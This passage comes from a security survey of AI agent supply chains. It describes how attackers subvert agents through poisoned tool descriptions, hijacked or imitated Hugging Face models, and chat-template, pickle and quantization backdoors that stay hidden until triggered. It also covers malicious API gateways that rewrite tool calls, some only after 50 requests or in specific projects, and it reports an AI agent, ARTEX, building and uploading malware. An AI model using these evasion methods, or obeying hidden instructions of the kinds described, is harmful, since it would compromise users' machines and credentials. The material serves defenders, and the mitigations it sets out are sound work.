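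This is harder to apply to models because they don't form a single ranking from least to most protected. Gong and colleagues showed that the order can change with what the attacker wants. The minimum therefore has to include protections that don't depend on the model, such as a payment limit or human approval. It also has to cover failures. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) reports that one router, when part of its software was unreachable, accepted its configuration as usual but sent everything to a single default. An agent should compare the model name in each response with the list for that task and stop if it doesn't match. An attacker could still steer requests to the most expensive model, so the company also needs a cap on model spending.

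### Plugins that win by description

An agent with a large plugin collection usually picks a plugin in two steps. A search component compares the task with every plugin's description and returns a shortlist. The agent's model then reads the shortlist and picks one. Plugin authors write the text that both steps depend on. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent has to rely on this text even when the code behind it is harmless.

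In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested how well a false description can steer an agent's choice of tool. Their attacker publishes one tool and can't see the agent's model, its search component, the other tools or the users' requests. The attacker builds an imitation of the system and uses it to tune a two-part description. One part is meant to get the tool onto the shortlist, and the other is meant to get it chosen from there.

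The tests covered eight models, collections of 199 and 9,650 genuine tools, and seven tasks for each collection, with every task phrased in 100 ways. With the simpler of two tuning methods, agents chose the malicious tool 83% to nearly 100% of the time in the small collection and 78% to 93% of the time in the large one. These rates come close to the perfect steering assumed in the earlier arithmetic. Even in the large collection, the single malicious tool reached the shortlist of five about 95% of the time. On one task, removing the part of its description aimed at the search component cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 63%, and removing instead the part aimed at the model cut it to 5%.

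Existing defences did little. Two models trained to ignore planted instructions still chose the malicious tool at least 87% of the time. A perplexity check on short stretches of text missed six of the seven malicious descriptions that the simpler method had produced for the small collection. The descriptions read like good descriptions of a suitable tool and contain no obvious order for a model to refuse or gibberish for a filter to catch.

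Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, got similar results with appealing wording alone. They tuned the names, descriptions and input fields of malicious tools and tested them on four models in ten simulated jobs, such as managing an investment portfolio. When the attacker knew the agent's field and tools, the agents called the malicious tool 81% to 95% of the time. In these attacks, the three open-weight models still completed at least 97% of the users' tasks while passing personal data to the attacker, so a user would have noticed little. When the attacker didn't know the agent's field and tools, the call rate ranged from 23% for GPT-4o-mini to 83% for Gemma 3.

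A warning in the agent's instructions cut the success rate of attackers without inside knowledge from 83% to 61% on Gemma 3 and from 23% to 11% on GPT-4o-mini, so Mo and colleagues are a bit too harsh in calling prompt-based defences nearly useless. Against attackers who knew the field, the warning lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points. Both studies used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models resist planted instructions better, but it is unclear whether that helps against a description that contains no instructions.

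A malicious plugin can do harm even if the agent doesn't choose it. *MindGuard* (2025) describes attacks in which the agent only reads the plugin's description, which leads it to call a legitimate tool that the user didn't ask for, or to call the right tool with the wrong values. In the invoice agent, a currency converter's description could change the account number that the agent gives to the accounting plugin. Blocking the converter from running would not prevent this, because the agent only has to read the description.

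The remedies for routers also apply fairly well to plugins. If the company's settings send every payment to one named accounting plugin, a rival plugin's description can't affect the choice. If the search covers only plugins that the company has admitted, an outsider's entry never reaches the shortlist, but the company then has to check for misleading text as well as harmful code before admitting a plugin. Shen and colleagues report 97.6% accuracy for a panel of automated and other reviewers, but that figure combines openly harmful instructions with subtly tuned wording, which is harder to catch.

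### Popularity as a signal

People and programs both use popularity to choose among thousands of similar plugins and models. HuggingGPT, for example, ranked the models suited to a task by their downloads on Hugging Face and gave ChatGPT only the top few to choose from. The studies of tool selection did not estimate what it costs to fake popularity, so any comparison of costs has to start from how each popularity count is produced.

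Download counts are probably the easiest to fake. They record requests for a file, not satisfied users, and a script can request a file many times. The main obstacle is whatever filtering the platform does. Ratings are harder to fake because each one normally needs an account, but a new plugin in a narrow category may need only a handful to rank first.

A high benchmark rank takes more work to get, because the submitted model has to answer the questions correctly. Training on the test questions can achieve that without making the model any better at other work. Even a rank earned without such training is weak evidence of security. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, more capable models were only slightly harder to hijack. A model with harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger activates could also keep its rank, because the benchmark would never contain the trigger.

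An attacker may not need to fake downloads or reviews. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a harmless, working plugin, whose name and description the attacker tunes to appear in many different marketplace searches. Real people install it, so its download count and any good reviews are real too. The attacker adds the harmful part later, in an update. Li and colleagues did not test how many people would install such a plugin, but the attacker's effort is mostly in making something useful and then waiting.

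Attackers can also use low prices to attract an agent's traffic. OpenRouter picks a provider for a model partly by price, so a dishonest provider that got onto the platform could win requests by charging less than its costs. Unlike a fake download, this would lose the attacker money on every request, but an attacker who wants to read company data might accept the loss.

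## Reused names and harmful files in downloaded models

The company behind the invoice agent runs its local model from a file that an employee downloaded from a model hub, so the company has to trust something a stranger may have made. The name the employee typed may have led to a different model from the one they wanted, or the correct file may contain something harmful.

### Names that change hands

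Hugging Face gives each model a two-part name, Author/ModelName. A program that asks for a model by this name normally gets the latest version. Two accounts can't have the same author name at once, but Saraf and Balassiano (2025) reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when someone deleted an account, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then publish a different model under the old name, and every program that still used the name would download it. Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

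If an owner deletes an account without transferring its models, requests for those models fail until someone registers the name again, so users may notice the outage and switch to another model. If the owner first transfers the models to another account, for example after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and programs keep working. But if the owner then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and programs get the attacker's model. They receive no error, and their code still contains the name that a developer once checked.

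Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the problem on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and marks those that Google has verified as deployable. Some of the verified models came from author accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own computers, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This got them into the model's container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the endpoint's permissions and, through these, initial access to a customer's cloud environment. They removed the harmful code after each demonstration.

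They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could take over. Some of these references were in places developers rarely check, such as default settings and example notebooks.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, and blocks their deployment. This shortens the exposure but may not end it, because an attacker could register a deleted name between scans, and the next scan may then find an account in place. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Hugging Face may have tightened its rules since then, but it is safer for a company to assume that someone else can register a deleted name.

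A company can protect itself by keeping its own copy of a model or by asking for one exact version, which a new owner's repository won't contain. The invoice agent's file is already on the company's disk, so a change in the repository's ownership can't affect it. The risk returns if the company adds a second server whose setup script downloads the model by name. An agent that picks models from the hub while it works faces the same risk each time it chooses a new one.

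Even a model whose name has never changed hands is only as safe as the hub that hosts it. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

### Names that look right

An attacker who can't get the original name can use a similar one. In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the account copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

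The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. A person might wonder why an unknown account was publishing an OpenAI model, but an agent that ranks models by downloads, as HuggingGPT did, would probably have put this one near the top.

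The script got its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what it did without editing the repository. Requesting one exact version of the repository would not have prevented this, because the script would still have run whatever commands the site contained that day.

Attackers also imitated Qwen2, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at least twice in 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository from March that contained only a 10-kilobyte file and no weights. Loading the file gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet checked the file.

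A larger campaign began in September. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, summarises the findings of the security firm Pluto Security, which traced 31 harmful repositories to seven accounts. The attackers targeted servers with graphics processors and offered their owners what looked like small Qwen2 models for testing. The most popular repository contained no model. It installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers, and some versions also opened a backdoor for remote control.

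This repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Far fewer servers may have been infected, and Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

### Code that runs when the model loads

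The harmful part of a downloaded model can be the code that runs when a program loads the model, the chat template or the weights. In the fake Qwen2 models, it was the code.

Some model files can run code because of how they store data. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can add instructions that do something else. ReversingLabs, a security company, found malware in pickle files on Hugging Face in early 2025. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

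A model can also come with its own Python files, which some unusual designs need. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, normally runs these files only if the developer turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. The code then runs before the library reads any weights, with the same access as the program loading the model. The autumn Qwen2 campaign relied on this setting, so it didn't need to exploit a software flaw. Hugging Face's scanners, which Protect AI and JFrog supply, checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but missed what the Python code did.

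In November 2026, an AI agent published harmful models of this kind, according to JFrog research summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On 24 November, a new account uploaded a fake Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the machine that had built it, apparently as a test, and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included the uploader's API key and database password, and showed that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

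The fake Llama combined three methods of attack: custom Python code, two pickle files and a chat template designed to break out of its restricted environment. Current software blocks the pickle files and the template by default. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, has rejected such pickle files since version 2.6, and Transformers runs templates in a sandbox that isolates them from the rest of the machine. Custom code runs only with the developer's permission, but it then runs outside the sandbox.

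Five hours later, the same account published a second model. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The agent's first attempt was clumsy, but the agent had a version that was harder to detect ready the same afternoon, so repeated attempts probably take little effort.

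The program sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so limiting model servers to Hugging Face traffic would not have stopped the theft. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it.

Flaws in the libraries can also let a model run code without the developer's permission. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) describes another flaw that let malicious models run code. It is therefore safer to load a new model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys, even with custom code turned off.

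### The chat template

A company that refuses pickle files and custom code still has to run the chat template, the small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template runs on every request and can add text that the model reads but the user never sees.

Most of the evidence concerns GGUF, a format that packs weights, template and settings into a single file. GGUF files usually contain quantized models, which are compressed to fewer bits per weight. According to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, compression can shrink a model by 50 to 75 percent, so it can run on an ordinary business computer. The companies that train models typically publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the GGUF versions. Anyone can download one of these files, replace the template and publish the result without training anything.

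Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested what an attacker could achieve by altering a model's chat template. They used 18 models from seven families and four inference engines, the programs that run models. Their change added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. Without a trigger phrase in the user's message, the altered template produced the same text as the original, and the models did no measurably worse on ordinary questions. With the trigger, their factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the models included web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time.

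The template puts the attacker's text ahead of the developer's instructions, at the top of what the model reads, where the model gives it the most authority. Many defences against planted instructions examine the user's message or the text that tools return, and neither contains the attacker's instruction. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 agent tasks from two security benchmarks, and their altered templates got past every defence they tested from those benchmarks. The researchers suggest that models may become easier to exploit this way as they get better at following instructions.

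Fogel and colleagues also attacked working software. Their templates led to stolen credentials and poisoned code when used with BrowserUse, an agent that operates a web browser, and OpenHands, a coding agent. In a real multi-agent system, a single altered model file compromised the deployment and passed poisoned code to other software. An altered template can therefore harm software that never loads the model but relies on what the model wrote.

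The invoice agent has the same weakness. Its local model reads the page with the bank details, and the contractor wrote that page. If the local model had an altered template and the contractor knew the trigger, a phrase on the invoice could make the model return the wrong account number. The local model can't pay anyone, but the cheap model would pass the number to the accounting plugin.

Attackers have now used altered templates outside the laboratory. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan by the security project Malspark that covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün found five malicious models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the title's "2400+ Victims" is an upper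 limit for these repositories.

One account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, their template added a false system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

The other account, Mir2k, uploaded two "uncensored" models. Attached to each file after the weights, in a part the model-loading software doesn't read, was a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), both templates were clean at first. On 26 November, the account replaced them with versions that made the models begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. Someone who checked only the templates before that date would have approved both models. People who downloaded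 the models before the change have the trojan on their disks but not the template that produces the command to start it.

Loading these five models does no harm on its own. The trojan starts only if a person runs the command that the model prints. The other attack requires an agent with permission to use the command line, but coding agents often have that permission because they need it to run tests.

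All five repositories were offline by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security report. A copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads, was still available that day on Ollama, another source of models. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, because its digest matched the malicious file's. A digest can therefore help find copies of a known malicious file that remain on other sites or a company's own disks after a takedown.

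### The weights

A model can also have a backdoor in its weights, with no suspicious code or template to find. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights how it will respond to a particular trigger.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied how such backdoors could get into agents. Developers often improve an agent by training its model on records of earlier tasks, including the web pages it visited and the tools it called. The researchers tested three routes. An attacker could supply some of the records directly, plant instructions in the web pages or tools that the developer uses to produce them, or publish a backdoored base model that the developer then trains on clean records.

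Poisoning as little as 2% of the records made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared. All three routes worked. Two guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs and outputs, and a defence that examines the weights all failed to stop the behaviour.

The third route matters most for companies that download models. These results suggest that if the invoice company trained its local model further on its own past invoices, it couldn't count on the extra training to erase anything a stranger had hidden in the model.

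Compression gives attackers another way to hide a backdoor. If compression rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can move the original weight between these values without changing the compressed model. By adjusting many weights this way, an attacker can make the full-size model behave well while its compressed version does something harmful.

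GGUF's compression methods are more complicated than simple rounding, and earlier attacks did not work on them. *Mind the Gap* introduced the first attack that does. The attack compares the original weights with their compressed versions to work out how far each weight can move. In tests on three popular models and nine types of GGUF compression, the compressed and full-size versions differed in harmful behaviour by up to 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85 for inserting content chosen by the attacker, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

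A volunteer could download a model that passes every test, compress it with standard software and publish the result, unaware that the compression had activated a backdoor. A company that runs a compressed GGUF version should therefore test that exact file, because tests of the full-size model can miss the backdoor.

### Which defence reaches which place

The defences against harmful code, templates and weights overlap surprisingly little.

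| Defence | Code that runs on loading | Chat template | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors files, no custom code | Blocks it, apart from library flaws | No effect | No effect |
| Hugging Face's scanners | Catch some known types | Missed the altered templates that Fogel and colleagues tested | Not designed for this |
| Running the template in a sandbox | Stops templates that try to run code | Doesn't stop added text | No effect |
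| The company's own reviewed template | No effect | Replaces the altered one | No effect |
| Testing the exact file that will run | May reveal it, if the test machine records what the model's code does | Works only if a test includes the trigger | Works only if a test includes the trigger |
| Limited permissions for the agent | No effect, because the code runs outside the agent's controls | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

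Safetensors also prevents Mir2k's trick of attaching a program after the weights, because the loader rejects files with unexplained extra data. But a safetensors model still has a chat template, usually in a separate file, so switching to safetensors doesn't prevent someone from adding instructions to the template.

Templates are the easiest of the three places to fix, because they are short and a person can read them. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. Most harmless files therefore share a template with many others, and a company can compare the template in its download with the one the model's original developer published. If they differ, the company should find out why. The change may be harmless, because volunteers also edit templates to fix errors. The company can also ignore the file's template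 and supply its own reviewed copy, as ThreatRoundup advises. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and hidden data without running them, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

A company can also reduce its risk by downloading the full-size weights from the original developer's account and compressing them itself, so that it no longer depends on a volunteer's template or conversion. It still depends on the original developer, because a backdoor designed to appear after compression would still appear when the company does the compression.

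For model weights, limiting what the agent can do matters more than inspecting the file. If the invoice agent checks every account number against the one on record for that supplier, a wrong number from the local model can't redirect a payment, whether it came from a backdoor or an ordinary error. A person would then need to confirm any change of account with the supplier.

### How common harmful models are

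Malspark's scan found one malicious repository in about 655,000. This somewhat understates the danger, because all five malicious repositories contained GGUF files and most repositories on Hugging Face don't. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, so about one in 45,000 of them was malicious.

This rate is about 450 times lower than the 1% chance of a bad component used in the earlier arithmetic. A company that picked 20 GGUF repositories at random would have about a 0.04% chance of getting at least one of the malicious ones, compared with 18% in the earlier example. The company also takes this risk only once per downloaded file, however often the agent uses it.

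But the true rate is higher than one in 45,000. The scan covered only what was online on a single day, so it missed repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake Privacy Filter and the models that ARTEX had uploaded two days earlier. It looked for harmful templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it could not count backdoors in weights, and nobody knows how common those are.

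People also don't choose models at random, so attackers put their files where people will look, under familiar names or at the top of a trending list. The fake Privacy Filter was one repository among millions, but for most of a day it may have been among the first that visitors to Hugging Face saw.

A company's risk therefore depends more on how it chooses its models than on the average rate. All five models in Malspark's scan came from unknown accounts and were advertised as having fewer restrictions or helping with hacking. An employee who downloads a well-known model from its developer's own account is unlikely to encounter similar models. An agent that searches the hub for whatever is popular that day is much more exposed, and it may have the command-line access that timdedid's models were designed to exploit.

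## Gateways that can read and alter an agent's traffic

A downloaded model stays on the company's own disk, but when an agent reaches a model through a gateway, every request and reply passes through a computer that someone else usually runs. The invoice agent sends disputed bills through a gateway.

Companies have good reasons to accept a gateway's access to their traffic. A gateway offers fallback models and a single account for many providers, and it takes every request in one format, so a developer writes the connection only once. It often costs less too. Where providers don't sell access directly, or limit it, a gateway may be the only practical way to reach a model. Gateways range from cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock to small shops that resell access. They also include LiteLLM, open-source software that companies can run themselves.

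Most agents make it easy to add a gateway. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25 interactive agents and chat programs where a custom address would make sense. Of these, 23 let users enter their own key or address.

### Where the encryption ends

Web encryption protects data between the two ends of a connection. When an agent uses a gateway, the gateway is the other end. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the path of a request, which goes roughly like this:

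1. The agent encrypts the request and sends it to the gateway, with a key that the gateway issued.
2. The gateway decrypts the request, checks the key and picks one of its own accounts at a provider.
3. It attaches that account's key and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection.
4. The gateway decrypts the provider's reply, counts the tokens for billing and sends the reply on to the agent.

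All traffic is in plain text between the two connections, so the gateway can store or change it. The operator doesn't have to break any encryption, because the customer entered the gateway's address voluntarily. The usual certificate check only confirms that the agent has reached the gateway it asked for.

Gateways also buy from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an analysis of a study discussed below, repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company hosting the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer's settings contain only the reseller's address. If the aggregator alters a reply, the reseller passes it on without knowing.

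A chain of gateways is riskier than a pool of models of the same size, because every request passes through every gateway, while a bad model in a pool handles only its share of the calls. If each gateway has an independent 1% chance of being bad, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of four is bad and handles all the traffic.

### Copied secrets and altered replies

A dishonest gateway can copy or change what passes through it. The customer has no way to notice copying, because the replies are still correct. The gateway can read whatever the agent puts in its requests, which can include internal instructions and the contents of files, including any passwords.

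An altered reply leaves evidence, but the agent has no original to compare it with. The harm depends on which part of the reply the gateway changes. A person who reads a false answer may doubt it, but the agent's software often carries out a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use, without anyone reading it. A coding agent's tools can include the command line, so an altered call can run with the developer's permissions. The model's safety training doesn't help, because the gateway changes the reply after the model has produced it.

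Luo and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the part of a reply that an agent executes. On a large set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness they had introduced. On real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites, the altered code defeated a hidden security check in 69.0% of cases while still passing the public tests. The agents reported success because the public tests checked whether the code worked, not whether it was safe. In a benchmark of more general tasks, the alterations misdirected agents 89.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. A resistant model helps against prompt injection, which has to persuade the model, but a gateway can alter the reply without persuading it.

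The invoice agent only needs its frontier model's opinion on the extra €380, so the company can disable tools for those requests. But that instruction also passes through the gateway. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 gateways that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and four returned tool calls that the request had forbidden. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The agent's own software should still discard any tool call that the request did not allow. The gateway could also change the model's answer from "query this amount" to "the company agreed to it", so the payment needs a check that doesn't depend on that answer.

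### What 428 gateways did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such behaviour so far, published in April as *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 gateways from Taobao, its second-hand counterpart Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free gateways from public communities.

At each gateway, the researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent that ran in a sandbox. They gave the agent a mix of their own tasks and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. These tasks naturally lead to shell commands and package installations. The sandbox executed every tool call the gateway returned and recorded changes to files, network connections and running programs. A separate analysis agent then reviewed anything suspicious. A gateway counted as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package that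 an attacker controlled.

As bait, the researchers also sent the gateways login keys for Amazon's cloud, whose use they could trace, and the private key to a small Ethereum wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
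| Took cryptocurrency from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The theft from the wallet came to less than $50. The triggers are more worrying, because they defeat the precaution of testing a gateway before relying on it. One gateway left tool calls unaltered for 50 requests before it began to change them. Another altered them only when the agent was running commands without asking for permission, and only in projects written in Rust or Go.

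These counts are therefore minimums. Other gateways may have had triggers that the tests never activated, and a gateway that copied a key without using it would have gone undetected. The results also don't show whether paying for access is safer. The injection rate was 3.6% among the paid gateways and 2% among the free ones, but the first figure is based on a single case.

Liu and colleagues sampled cheap and free gateways, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, account for most of the free ones. The study excluded enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. Its 2% figure is reasonable grounds for caution about a free gateway from a public list, but it provides little evidence about an established company with a contract and a reputation to lose.

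Wu and colleagues' newer test of 20 gateways found no confirmed injection in 3,332 responses. Most of the gateways had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal. But the researchers sent a fixed set of ordinary, separate requests, which would not have triggered an injection that waits for a long autonomous session. The sample was also small. If one gateway in 28 injected code, as in Liu and colleagues' paid group, a sample of 20 would include no such gateway about half the time.

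Some of the 20 gateways had other problems, including signs that a few might be serving a different model from the one advertised. For identical requests, five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider's own service. A gateway might have added hidden text to the requests or inflated the count, and a customer can't tell which. One gateway where the researchers could check their account balance had charged them for the extra tokens.

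### Honest gateways in the wrong hands

A gateway can expose its customers even if its operator means no harm, for instance by using a leaked key. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that gateway operators use. Strangers used it for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4, and the researchers could view more than seven Codex sessions. They could not always tell whether a gateway operator or someone else had picked up the key.

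The researchers also set up poorly protected gateways as decoys, at 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. Outsiders found these and built them into working supply chains. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. An attacker in the researchers' position could have changed those commands without needing a trigger or disguise. The people running the sessions had presumably chosen some other gateway and could not see that their traffic was passed on to the decoys.

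The gateway software can also come from an attacker. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Accounts of how they did it conflict. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* and Liu et al. both attribute the compromise to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's public package instead of a private one with the same name.

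PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) contradicts it. According to PyPI, the attackers obtained a publishing token through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give more detail in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and it ran the scanner in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases, where Trivy could read long-lived publishing credentials. PyPI and LiteLLM had direct access to the evidence and agree, so the stolen token is the explanation to rely on.

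The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. On a gateway server, those secrets probably include the keys for every provider the company uses. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's usual total of roughly 1,700. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components.

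A company that hosts its own gateway doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it has to keep the software up to date. A flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in August let anyone with a valid user key make the gateway send its provider keys to an address of their choice. It was one of eleven LiteLLM flaws that were added to a public database of Python vulnerabilities on 1 October. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, none of the eleven is recorded as affecting releases from 1.97.0 onwards.

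An attacker may be able to add a gateway where the company had none. The address an agent sends its requests to is normally set by one line in a settings file or on the command line. Coding agents look for instruction files in the folder they open and follow them. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, reports that one of the security firm's customers had such a file in a Downloads folder, with instructions to install a malicious package. Anything installed this way could run with the developer's permissions and change the address, which would send the agent's later traffic through the attacker's gateway.

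The firm warns that just visiting a website can plant such a file. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the firm could not establish how the file had arrived in this case, but stopped the agent before any code ran. In the firm's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. David, a security engineer, advises against starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user doesn't control. A company could also block model traffic on its network to any address except the approved one, so that a changed setting causes an error instead of silently rerouting the traffic.

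### Three defences for the customer

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can add without the provider's help. They used artificial commands generated by their own scripts, so the results indicate how the defences compare, but not how well they would work in real use.

| Defence | Plain injection | Swapped package name | Injection behind a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
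| Allowlist | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Tamper-evident log | Records it | Records it | Records it | None |

The allowlist refuses any shell command that downloads from an unlisted domain or installs an unlisted package. It needs the package list as well as the domain list because a gateway can replace a package's name with a nearly identical one that the attacker has registered in the same trusted index. All the false alarms came from legitimate installers on sites missing from the list. For an agent that runs 200 commands a day, a 1% false alarm rate means about two wrongly blocked commands a day.

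An attacker who knows about the allowlist can get around it. In a simple test, the attacker succeeded every time, either by placing the harmful code on an approved domain or by first getting a script onto the machine and later running it with an innocent-looking command. The allowlist also covers only shell commands. For the invoice agent, the account-number check and a payment limit would serve the same purpose.

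Anomaly screening scores each command on features such as risky shell patterns. Its 6.7% false alarm rate would produce about 13 false alarms a day at 200 commands a day. When tuned to the allowlist's 1% false alarm rate, it caught only 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the swapped package names. It makes more sense for deciding which commands a person should look at first.

The log stores each request and reply with a digest, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It blocks nothing, but after an incident the company can use it to identify which sessions passed through a bad gateway and which credentials it has to replace.

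Permission prompts may catch some altered commands. Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls through their own test gateway to four agents, including Codex and Claude Code. The agents accepted the format of nearly all the calls, and none checked whether the reply was the provider's original. A prompt or sandbox could still have stopped the commands from running. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands, so prompts offer weak protection. Agents that run commands without asking don't have even this protection, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) found that attacks through gateways are particularly effective against agents in their most autonomous mode.

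None of these measures stops a gateway from copying secrets. The best protection is to keep secrets out of the traffic, as the invoice agent does with bank details. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the gateway inside a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of what code is running there, and the agent checks it before sending anything. This would guard against copying as well as alteration, but the operator of every gateway in a chain would have to install it.

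### What a provider's signature would add

A provider could sign each reply so that the agent can detect any later change. Email has worked this way for years under a standard called DKIM, in which the sender's mail server signs a message and the recipient can check the signature no matter how many other servers handled the message on the way. Liu and colleagues propose that a model provider sign the model's name, the tool's name and values, the reason the model stopped, and a random number that the agent put in its request. The random number prevents a gateway from reusing an old signed reply.

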